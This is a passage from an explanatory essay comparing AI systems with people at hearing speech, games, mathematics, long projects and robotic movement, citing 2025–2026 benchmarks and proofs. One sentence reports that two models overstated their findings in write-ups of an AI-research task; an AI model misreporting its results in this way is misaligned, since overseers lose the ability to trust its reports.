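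People were also clearly better than machines at transcribing speech damaged in transmission. In *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025), people did better than Whisper and Google's recogniser in every experiment, and the gap widened as the bursts of lost data grew longer.

The evidence on accents is mixed. *Accented sentence and word recognition* compared Whisper with 75 people on 300 English sentences, half of them from speakers with a Mexican Spanish accent. Whisper made more errors on the Spanish-accented speech than on the American, and was worse than people at recognising single words cut from the sentences. Any surrounding sentence, even a nonsensical one, helped Whisper recognise a word, whereas people benefited only when the sentence made the word easy to guess. *Automatic recognition of second language speech-in-noise*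 tested four recognisers on non-native speakers. Only Whisper matched or exceeded human accuracy, and according to Aldholmi it did so only when the noise was fairly low.

### Several people talking at once

The best model can now understand one of two simultaneous voices better than people can. In *Benchmarking Humans and Machines on Complex Multilingual Speech Understanding Tasks*, Kankanala, Chandra and Ganapathy (2025) mixed pairs of three-minute stories, one read by a man and one by a woman, at equal loudness. They told 40 listeners which voice to follow, then asked multiple-choice questions about both stories. In Hindi, native speakers answered 91.0% of questions about the chosen story correctly, compared with 97.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio. All the other models tested also did worse than native speakers.

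People scored 59.0% on the story they were supposed to ignore, and Gemini scored 82.5%. People focus on one voice at the expense of the other, while Gemini processed both despite its instructions. Memory may also explain part of Gemini's advantage, since listeners had to remember three minutes of speech before answering.

Overlapping speech is much harder for machines to transcribe. Nguyen, Zmolikova and colleagues (2025), in *A Cocktail-Party Benchmark*, recorded several casual conversations in one room. Systems that used only the sound had error rates above 100%, and adding video roughly halved those rates. In *Xiaomi-CocktailASR-1 Technical Report* (2026), general-purpose recognisers had error rates between 60% and 160% on artificially mixed voices. A model that Xiaomi trained on such mixtures to follow one chosen speaker did much better.

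When speech recognisers fail on overlapping speech, they usually lose one of the voices altogether. When two people in a real meeting spoke at once, the recogniser in *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026) recovered only about 18% of the words of whichever speaker it picked up second. Its error rate on overlapping speech was 53%, or 38% with a second model. Overlaps made up only 3.2% of the meeting audio, so a recogniser can score well on whole meetings and still fail on overlaps. Comparing its performance with people's would require human transcripts of the same overlaps, made under the same conditions.

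### How much speech a child and a machine hear

Machines reached these results with far more speech than any child hears. A ten-year-old who has slept ten hours a night has been awake for about 51,000 hours, so the child cannot have heard more speech than that. Assuming roughly four hours of speech a day, the child has heard about 15,000 hours.

| Learner | Hours of speech | Compared with the child |
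|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 2,000 | One-seventh |
| Child of ten, at four hours a day | 15,000 | 1 |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 120,000 | 8 times |
| Whisper, first version | 680,000 | 45 times |
| Whisper large-v3 | Over 4.4 million | 300 times |

The 2016 system needed less speech than a child hears in two years, but it also learned from about 350 million words of text, relied on a pronunciation dictionary and handled only telephone calls. Only the later systems, trained on far more varied recordings, stay accurate in noise. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Whisper, whose training hours cover many languages.

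A child also starts with an ear and a brain shaped by evolution, can see what people are talking about, and gets a response when it speaks. Whisper had none of these advantages, but it had transcripts of its recordings, which a child learning to talk does not. The child also learns to understand and produce speech, while Whisper learned only to turn it into text. A machine can therefore match people at transcription without learning as efficiently as they do or in the same way.

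When noise hid part of a sentence, listeners in Patman and Chodroff's study tended to write down the fragments they had caught, while Whisper often filled the gap with a fluent, grammatical phrase that nobody had said.

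## Games, mathematics and long projects

Reasoning and planning are harder to date than sight or hearing because no single organ produces them. Bonobos and orangutans can save a tool they will need the next day, so simple planning probably goes back to the common ancestor of the great apes, more than ten million years ago. The tasks researchers use to compare machines with people are much more recent. People have played Go for at least 2,500 years and chess for about 1,500, and formal proof is about as old as Go.

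Games, mathematics and long projects differ in how clearly their goals and possible steps are defined. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal and who has won. A mathematician trying to prove a theorem has an equally definite goal but no list of possible next steps. A project that takes days or weeks may not have a definite goal, because the client may be unsure what a good result would look like. Machines beat the world's best players at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016, and solved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. They have only partly matched people at long projects.

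### Chess: search with an evaluation function

A chess program looks ahead by listing every legal move, every reply to each move, every answer to each reply and so on. It can rarely follow these lines to the end of the game, so it stops after a set number of moves and scores the positions it has reached. It does this with a formula called an evaluation function, which adds up features such as the pieces each side has left and the safety of the kings. The program then works backwards through the tree of moves, selecting the move with the highest score at its own turns and the move with the lowest score at its opponent's.

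A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead for each side means examining 35^12, or about 3 × 10^18, positions. IBM's Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions a second, so the search would have taken it more than 500 years. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning avoids examining most of these positions. Once the program finds a reply that makes a move worse than an alternative it has already examined, it can ignore all the other replies to that move. If it always examines the best moves first, it needs to examine only about 2 × 35^6, or 3.7 billion, positions, which would take about 18 seconds at Deep Blue's speed.

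In May 1997 Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½ to 2½. It had 480 chips built for chess, and its evaluation function used about 8,000 features, which its engineers had chosen and weighted largely by hand with help from grandmasters. Kasparov could consider at most a few positions a second, yet he nearly drew the match. He knew from experience which moves deserved attention, and Deep Blue needed enormous speed to make up for lacking that knowledge.

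### Go: learning by self-play

The same approach failed at Go. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, and nobody managed to write a formula that judged positions well, because the value of a stone depends on patterns across the whole board. AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, used neural networks instead. One network learned to predict a good player's moves by training on 30 million positions from strong amateurs' games. AlphaGo then played against versions of itself, and another network learned from those games to estimate who would win from a given position. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, four games to one.

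DeepMind's AlphaZero, which followed in 2017, used no human games at all. It started with the rules and a single network whose weights were random. For any position, the network produces a probability for each legal move and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). Before each move, AlphaZero explores several hundred possible continuations. At every step of a continuation it follows the move with the highest value of

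Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through the move, and P is the network's probability for it. The search has visited the current position N times and tried this move n times, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. A move with Q = 0.6 and P = 0.2 that the search has tried 60 times scores 0.63. Another move, with Q = 0.5 and P = 0.3, tried only 9 times, scores 0.80, so the search follows that one next. AlphaZero therefore spends its time on moves that have turned out well and on promising moves it has tried less often.

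AlphaZero's search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so the network can train on its own searches. After each game AlphaZero plays against itself, training shifts the network's probabilities towards the moves that the search explored most, and its value estimates towards the actual result. The improved network then makes the next search stronger. This training requires no human teacher because the rules determine who won.

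After nine hours of training on about 5,000 of Google's chips, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program. It won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish, so it had learned some of the selectiveness that Deep Blue lacked. But this took 44 million practice games, whereas a person who played ten games a day for 70 years would play about 255,000.

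### Training on answers that a program can check

The systems behind the mathematical results of 2026 are large language models, networks that first learn to predict the next word or word fragment in vast amounts of text. Developers then train them by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, a method called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. As the podcaster Rob Wiblin explains in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks which attempts succeeded or made progress, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what worked.

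In a common version, the model writes several solutions to the same problem, and each gets 1 point if its answer is right and 0 if not. If two out of eight are right, the average is 0.25, so the right solutions are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training makes the words of the right solutions more probable and those of the wrong solutions less probable, in proportion to these differences. Habits such as checking an intermediate result or abandoning a hopeless approach become more common because solutions that contain them are right more often, so nobody has to show the model how to reason.

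The method resembles self-play in that the model learns from outcomes. But AlphaZero started with random weights, while a language model has already been trained on much of what people have written, including a large part of the mathematics of the past 2,400 years.

### Mathematics in 2026

The mathematician Daniel Litt recalled in *A beginning for mathematics* (September 2026) that AI systems could not reliably add two numbers three years earlier. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. Since May 2026, AI systems have been solving problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve.

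| Date in 2026 | Result | Open since |
|---|---|---|
| May | An OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how often one distance can recur among points on a plane | 1946 |
| September | OpenAI showed that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid | 2000, as a million-dollar prize problem |
| 6 October | An OpenAI model solved or made progress on 372 problems | Various dates |
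| 26 October | OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, about how sharply waves can focus | 1991 |
| 20 November | Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude | 1859 |

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 open problems. The model made progress on 372, fully solving 63% of those (roughly 6% of all the problems) and solving special cases of another 27%. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computation. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error and repaired 14 others, which they consider normal for research at this level.

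The model's success rate of 6% compares with a human rate of zero, since every problem on the list was open. Because the list contains only problems that people had failed to solve, the result does not show whether the model could have proved everything that people already had.

The solutions made heavy use of existing human work. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a technique of his own in the model's answers to two very different problems. Sauer had already found a few unexpected uses for the technique, which replaces one kind of geometric space with another, and was still looking for more. He called both solutions "deeply creative".

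OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) presents the proof of the local smoothing conjecture. The result settles two other central conjectures in every dimension. One of them, the Kakeya conjecture, concerns how little room it takes to turn a needle in every direction. Mathematicians had not proved the three-dimensional case until 2025.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns prime numbers, which thin out in a fairly regular way. The integral of 1/ln t from 2 to x estimates how many primes are below x. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the estimate is too high by only about 38,000. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that this error never exceeds a fixed multiple of √x × ln x.

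Most of the October results came from a single prompt, but Alpöge guided Claude on the Riemann Hypothesis for several months (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). According to Anthropic, Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis in August, though it found a related result. Alpöge writes, in a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz 2026), that he steered the work towards combining two ideas that had succeeded in a simpler setting, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also concludes that this proof, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required an expert's guidance. The proof is therefore a joint achievement of a person and a machine, and the October results are better evidence of what a model can do alone.

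Hardly anyone expected the proof so soon. The likely date on the forecasting site Metaculus was in the 2040s in July, and still about 2035 just before the announcement.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for one year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a smaller share of the AI results (a fifth) than of the human results of the past decade (a quarter). This comparison matters because a fast enough search can sometimes find a counterexample without much insight.

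Some critics deny that a proof nobody can follow is a mathematical achievement. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to give people insight and understanding. Alpöge released only computer code, and the written version runs to about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. But experts have unpacked at least one of the October proofs, according to the subtitle of Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). That proof establishes a weaker statement than the Riemann hypothesis. The critics are right that explaining a theorem is part of a mathematician's work, and machines have matched people less clearly at explaining theorems than at finding proofs.

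### What a check in Lean guarantees

Mathematicians accepted the Riemann proof within a day, before anyone understood it, because a computer could check it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that people normally leave it to software. The most popular software among mathematicians is Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes the large library of verified mathematics that comes with it, called Mathlib.

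In Lean, a theorem and its proof are both written as code. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results by a fixed set of rules. Human referees may accept a plausible step without working through it, but the kernel rejects a proof if any step is missing.

The guarantee covers only the statement in the code, which may differ from the one in the paper. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, gives an example. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is greater than 2. It would be easy to write this in Lean as a claim about all natural numbers, but that claim is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would still accept the claim as a well-formed statement, although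 nobody could prove it.

A more practical danger is proving the wrong theorem. About 290 of OpenAI's October theorems came with Lean code, and for around 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew had no Lean code.

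Other people also need to be able to run the code, and the kernel itself must be free of errors. Lean's developers had to fix a bug in the kernel in 2026 that could have let a false proof through. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers dealt with each of these risks:

- Experts in number theory had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib.
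- Dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines of code and got the same result.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one, assuming that standard set theory is consistent.

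The proof could be wrong only if all the checkers shared an error, which makes it more certain than most proofs that people have read.

### Puzzles without instructions

Chess players and mathematicians know the rules before they start. ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, measures how well a system works out the rules for itself. It consists of small games, played on a coloured grid without instructions. The player has to try actions, see what changes, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The score depends partly on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so a player that solves a game only after many wasted actions scores low.

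The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reports that people could solve every game, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to the ARC Prize figures in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

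The 30-point difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores came from the software around the model, which controls things like how it receives the game state and records what it has tried. The standard scores are the fairer comparison because people took the test without a setup designed for them. On those scores, the models had not quite matched people. The adapted score suggests that the remaining difficulty was more with keeping track of a long game than with working out its rules. Developers had also known the format for eight months and may have trained their models on similar games. Even so, a weakness that looked fundamental in March had largely disappeared by November.

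### Time horizons

Projects are harder to compare than puzzles because they vary so much. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert takes to do it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

To find it, METR gives the model software tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

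probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and k measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1 and the horizon is 12 hours, the model succeeds at 80% of 3-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. A horizon of 12 hours therefore does not mean that the model can reliably do everything a person does in 12 hours.

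Time horizons doubled about every seven months until the middle of 2024 and, by Wiblin's account, about every four months after that. A METR employee gives figures for early 2026 in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 5 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. By July the best models had reached the top of METR's scale. Wiblin says they often completed tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours, but he gives no exact time horizon because METR had not been able to devise enough harder tasks.

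The human times come from professionals who had never seen the code. Wiblin thinks that someone who worked on it every day might finish some tasks in a tenth of the time, so a 12-hour task would take them little more than an hour. Repeated attempts do not fully make up for a model's unreliability, because it never succeeds at some tasks. METR's rule of thumb is that a model with a 50% success rate on a group of tasks always succeeds at about a third of them, sometimes succeeds at another third and never succeeds at the rest.

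Time horizons may also understate what models can do, because longer projects are easier to divide. Fixing one bug is hard to divide because each step depends on the one before, while a month's work usually splits into parts that different people can do at once. The METR employee suggests that agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on their own, might make steady progress on projects of any size once they could reliably do 80 hours of work. The likely obstacle is dividing the project well, which might itself take two months for a six-month project.

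Claude's work on Fermat's Last Theorem supports the more optimistic view. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, but nobody had put the whole proof into Lean. In August 2026, Anthropic gave the task to a team of Claude agents, which worked in parallel for eleven days, checked one another's statements and produced 13 million lines of code. People sometimes commented on priorities, but they wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. Unlike most project teams, the agents had the advantage that they could use Lean to check immediately whether each part was correct.

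### Freelance work and research

The Remote Labor Index tests projects for which no such check exists. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), using real jobs that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as designing a product or making an animation. Human judges decide whether a client would find the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at the time met this standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

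Half of these projects took the freelancer less than about 12 hours, so they are no longer than the software tasks that Opus 4.6 completed half the time in February. Nine months later, the best model still fell short on most of the freelance work, so length is evidently only part of what makes a project hard. Many of the jobs involve drawings, video or three-dimensional models, so the weaknesses in visual perception exposed by tests such as BabyVision may also have held models back.

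AI companies have a strong interest in projects that involve research on AI itself. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged by type of work from 25% for writing the code that serves models to users to 79% for monitoring training runs. Staff choose which tasks to hand over, presumably ones they think an agent might manage, so the success rate across all research would probably be lower.

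*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested a more open-ended part of research by asking models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the human method. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of its improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence about whether models can invent one.

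This failure is surprising given the mathematical results of the same month, since the outcome of a training method can also be measured. One difference may be that a model can test a step in a proof almost at once, whereas each idea about training requires an experiment that takes time and money and may give a noisy result. A researcher who can run only a few dozen experiments has to judge in advance which ideas are worth trying. However, the test covered one method and two models, and stronger models now exist.

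### Which part of reasoning and planning machines have matched

Machines have surpassed the best people at chess and Go, and have proved theorems that no mathematician who tried had been able to prove. They do about as well as professionals on two-fifths of a varied set of freelance projects. On the one careful test of inventing a new research method, they did much worse than the people who had invented the method.

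Wiblin reports that METR and others think the density of feedback best predicts where AI will improve fastest. This fits the order in which machines matched people. The rules of a game always give a clear result, and Lean checks every step of a proof, while a freelancer may wait days for a client's opinion. But results on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months without any automatic way to score the work. Either skills that models learn on checkable problems carry over to other work, or developers have found ways to train on human judgements of quality.

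All of these tasks take place on a computer, where a failed attempt usually does little harm and the machine can start again, whereas an ape that misjudges a branch may be injured or killed.

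## Moving about and handling objects

Machines have been slowest to match people at physical skill, although it combines some of the oldest human abilities. More than 500 million years ago, our ancestors were swimming towards things they could see. Vertebrates had legs by 365 million years ago, and primates have grasped branches for at least 55 million years.

Progress has been very uneven. A humanoid robot has run a half-marathon faster than any person, and driverless cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers in the same cities. Robots nearly match people at picking up and sorting rigid objects in places set up for robots. They are still far behind at fastening, threading, cooking and most other work with the hands, especially in an unfamiliar home. Much of the difference arises because hands have to press on things of every shape and softness, while a runner touches only the ground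 and a car should touch only the road.

### Learning to walk in simulation

The controller of a walking robot is usually a small neural network. About fifty times a second, it receives the angle and speed of each joint, the direction of gravity and the robot's intended speed. It then outputs a target angle for each joint, and the motors drive the joints towards those angles.

Engineers train this network by reinforcement learning on copies of the robot in a physics simulator. A typical reward for each moment is

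exp(−(v − v*)² / 0.25)

where v* is the requested speed and v the actual speed, in metres per second. If the request is 1 metre per second, a robot moving at 0.8 earns 0.85 and one standing still earns 0.02. The program subtracts penalties for falling, jerky movement and wasted energy. As the network learns to earn more reward, a gait emerges that nobody designed.

*Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) simulated 4,096 copies of a four-legged robot on a single graphics chip. The copies learned to cross rough ground and stairs in about 20 minutes, with roughly a month of practice between them. The resulting controller also worked on the real robot.

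No simulator is exact, so engineers deliberately vary the simulation. They give each copy of the robot a slightly different weight, motor strength and friction underfoot, and they shove some copies at random. A controller that can handle all these variations will probably handle the real robot too, since the real robot amounts to one more variation. *Simulation and Human Mocap* describes HOVER, a humanoid controller from the chipmaker NVIDIA and its collaborators that needed no further training when they moved it to the real world. It accepts commands ranging from a speed set by joystick to a whole-body pose, so another program can set the route while HOVER keeps the robot upright.

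Walking suits this method because little needs to be simulated accurately. Engineers know the robot's dimensions and weight, and the ground is mostly hard and still. Small errors also matter less, because the robot can correct them on its next step.

In April 2025 the fastest humanoid in Beijing's half-marathon took 2 hours and 40 minutes. A year later, a robot built by the phone maker Honor finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, about seven minutes faster than the human world record. Machines have now matched the best people at running on a prepared road, but the robots had a lane to themselves, and a paved course is a poor test of what legs evolved for. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind model that can make a humanoid walk, crouch and fetch things around a room. Parada acknowledges that the robots still need to move faster.

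### Driverless cars

People have been driving for only about 140 years, but driving relies on much older abilities, such as judging distance and predicting where others will move. The best evidence that machines have matched these abilities comes from Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the company's crashes up to January 2025 with those of human drivers in the same areas. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians.

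Most of these researchers worked for Waymo, and the human average includes people who were drunk, tired or driving old cars. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024), a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, partly addresses the second objection. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had two insurance claims for injuries, where ordinary drivers would have had about 26. It still had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent cars, which often brake automatically in an emergency.

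Neither study can establish much about deaths. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so 56.7 million miles of average driving would involve less than one death. The results also apply only to a few cities, most of them sunny. The cars still have trouble with unusual events that a person would handle easily. When a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic.

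In those cities, driverless cars have a much lower rate of injuries per mile than the average driver. But they needed far more practice than a teenager, who can learn to drive in about 50 hours.

### Why grasping is harder to simulate

A key that is a millimetre off will not go into the lock, while an error that small in placing a foot hardly affects a walk. The forces on a gripped object depend on exactly where each finger touches it, how slippery both surfaces are and how much they give, and they change abruptly when a finger starts to slip. Simulators are least accurate at modelling these forces. Cloth, cables and plastic bags are even harder to simulate because they can fold into countless shapes.

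A simulator for handling must also include the objects to be handled. Patches of rough ground are much alike, but a kitchen holds hundreds of kinds of object, and somebody must model each one. Engineers also need a new measure of success for each task, and "the shirt is neatly folded" is much harder to write as a formula than "the robot is moving at 1 metre per second".

Simulation can still produce impressive dexterity, but it can take far more practice than walking does. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained a five-fingered hand to turn the faces of a cube, using about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The real hand completed 20% of the hardest scrambles. The training took over 100,000 times as much practice as Rudin and colleagues' robot needed for walking, and it covered one rigid object. Methods improved between the two studies, which explains some of the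 gap but probably not most of it.

### How a model turns images into movements

Because of these difficulties, developers of robots that handle objects rely mainly on recordings of real movements. They usually train a vision-language-action model, which converts camera images and a written instruction into motor commands.

Training often starts with a model that has already learned from images and text on the internet, so it can recognise a watering can and interpret the phrase "bottom shelf". People then steer robots by remote control through thousands of tasks while a computer records the camera images, the instruction and every movement. From these recordings, the model learns to predict the operator's next movement, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. Google's RT-2, from 2023, divided each direction of movement into 256 steps and predicted the step's number as if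 it were a word. Many later models instead predict a smooth burst of movement lasting about a second.

When machines learn by imitation, small errors matter much more in tying a shoelace than in writing a sentence. A slightly wrong movement puts the robot in a position that no operator was ever in, where its predictions are less reliable, so the next error tends to be larger. Even without this effect, errors add up. If a task takes 100 movements and each has a 1% chance of ruining it, the robot succeeds 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the time. Developers therefore record operators recovering from mistakes, or let the robot practise and reinforce what works.

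Long tasks also need a plan. In an example from Google DeepMind (2025), a model sorting laundry by colour first works out in words that white clothes go in the white bin, and then which garment to pick up. In the 2026 version Parada describes, a separate reasoning model monitors the room, chooses the next step and checks whether it worked, while the vision-language-action model moves the robot.

Broad training of this kind helps. *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of robot abilities for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), cites a comparison by the Toyota Research Institute that used 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. A model trained on many tasks and then adjusted to one of them matched or outperformed a specialist on nearly every task. Parada reports that Google DeepMind's smaller model can adapt to a new two-armed robot from fewer than 200 examples.

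However, training data for robots remains scarce. The start-up Generalist AI said in November 2025 that it had collected 270,000 hours of real-world object handling, an exceptionally large amount for the field. OpenAI trained the first version of Whisper, its speech recognition model, on more than twice as many hours of speech. It could use existing recordings, whereas nearly every hour of robot data has to be performed by someone for the purpose.

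### How well robots handle objects

Rivière and Denain looked at robots' success rates, speed and ability to transfer a skill to new objects and places. They found that robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, and that few demonstrations showed any transfer. The table combines some of their figures with later ones from Google DeepMind.

| Task | Robot or developer | Success | Speed |
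|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied goods from shelves | Amazon's Vulcan | Over 99% | Close to a person's |
| Plugging in battery connectors | CATL | 99% | About a person's |
| Sorting metal brackets (November 2026) | Apollo 2 with Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 96% | Not published |
| Turning and sorting parcels | Figure | 95% | 4 times slower |
| Threading shoelaces | ByteDance | 83% | 5 times slower |
| Household challenges such as using a key | Physical Intelligence | 52% | 5 times slower, for the key |
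| Tying a rubbish bag (July 2026) | Apollo 2 with Gemini Robotics 2 | 44% | Not published |
| Screwing in a light bulb (July 2026) | Apollo 2 with Gemini Robotics 2 | 36% | Not published |

In the top rows, robots repeat the same kind of movement all day in places built around them. Vulcan, for example, is a fixed arm in an area that people do not enter. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports the July figures from Google DeepMind's own charts. The same robot screwed in a bulb 36% of the time and unscrewed one 92% of the time. Both tasks use much the same wrist and finger movements, but only screwing in requires lining up the thread, which suggests that precise contact is the difficulty.

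The bracket trial tested Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada announced on 10 November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). It took place on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2, picked loose metal brackets out of a bin and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. Apptronik's chief executive said that performance fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real line, after a few weeks of extra training. The journalist 宋 points out in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026) that the companies did not publish the number of attempts, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line ran.

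A 96% success rate would also mean many errors in a factory. *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 数智前线, gives for comparison the pace of a BMW line, which is one part every 37 seconds. At that pace, a robot would handle about 780 parts in an eight-hour shift and get about 31 of them wrong.

Homes are harder because nobody arranges them for robots. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of household challenges, including buttoning a shirt and opening a door with a key. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that Holson had thought home robots were 15 years away, but that robots started to meet the challenges within months. Physical Intelligence, the American start-up behind many of these successes, collected less than nine hours of recordings for most tasks. But its robots failed about half the time, and it did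 not show them opening an unfamiliar lock with a key.

Folding laundry and tidying are the household jobs closest to real use. Rivière and Denain found that robots were reasonably reliable at both, including in homes and with objects that were not part of their training. Cooking was furthest from real use. Robots had grilled meat and made a sandwich, but none had attempted a complete recipe for pasta or salad.

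### Language models as robot controllers

Most of those figures predate September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI did not build this general-purpose model for robots, but it turned out to be good at controlling them. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and some brushes and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. The result was good after five attempts.

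The most systematic test, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), gives a language model control of a simulated humanoid, the Unitree G1, for ten household and industrial tasks. For each task, the model gets five practice episodes, from which it may keep only the notes and programs it has written. It then faces ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. According to Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 test episodes. Five attempts is very little practice for a robot, and about as much as a person might want. However, the same model might do worse with real objects than in a simulator.

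How a model connects to the robot also matters. Anthropic found in July 2026 that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks by supervising a controller that engineers had already trained. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports that Astra, steering a two-armed robot from camera images, chose and picked up the right object 90% of the time, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When Astra had only a text description and a list of ready-made movements to choose from, it succeeded 25% of the time on an easier test.

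The current drawbacks are precision, speed and cost. In the tests that 数智前线 reports, Astra put a block in a bowl 19 times out of 20 but fitted a round puzzle piece only twice. Each decision took about 19 seconds. Putting a pen in a holder took four hours and cost $55.

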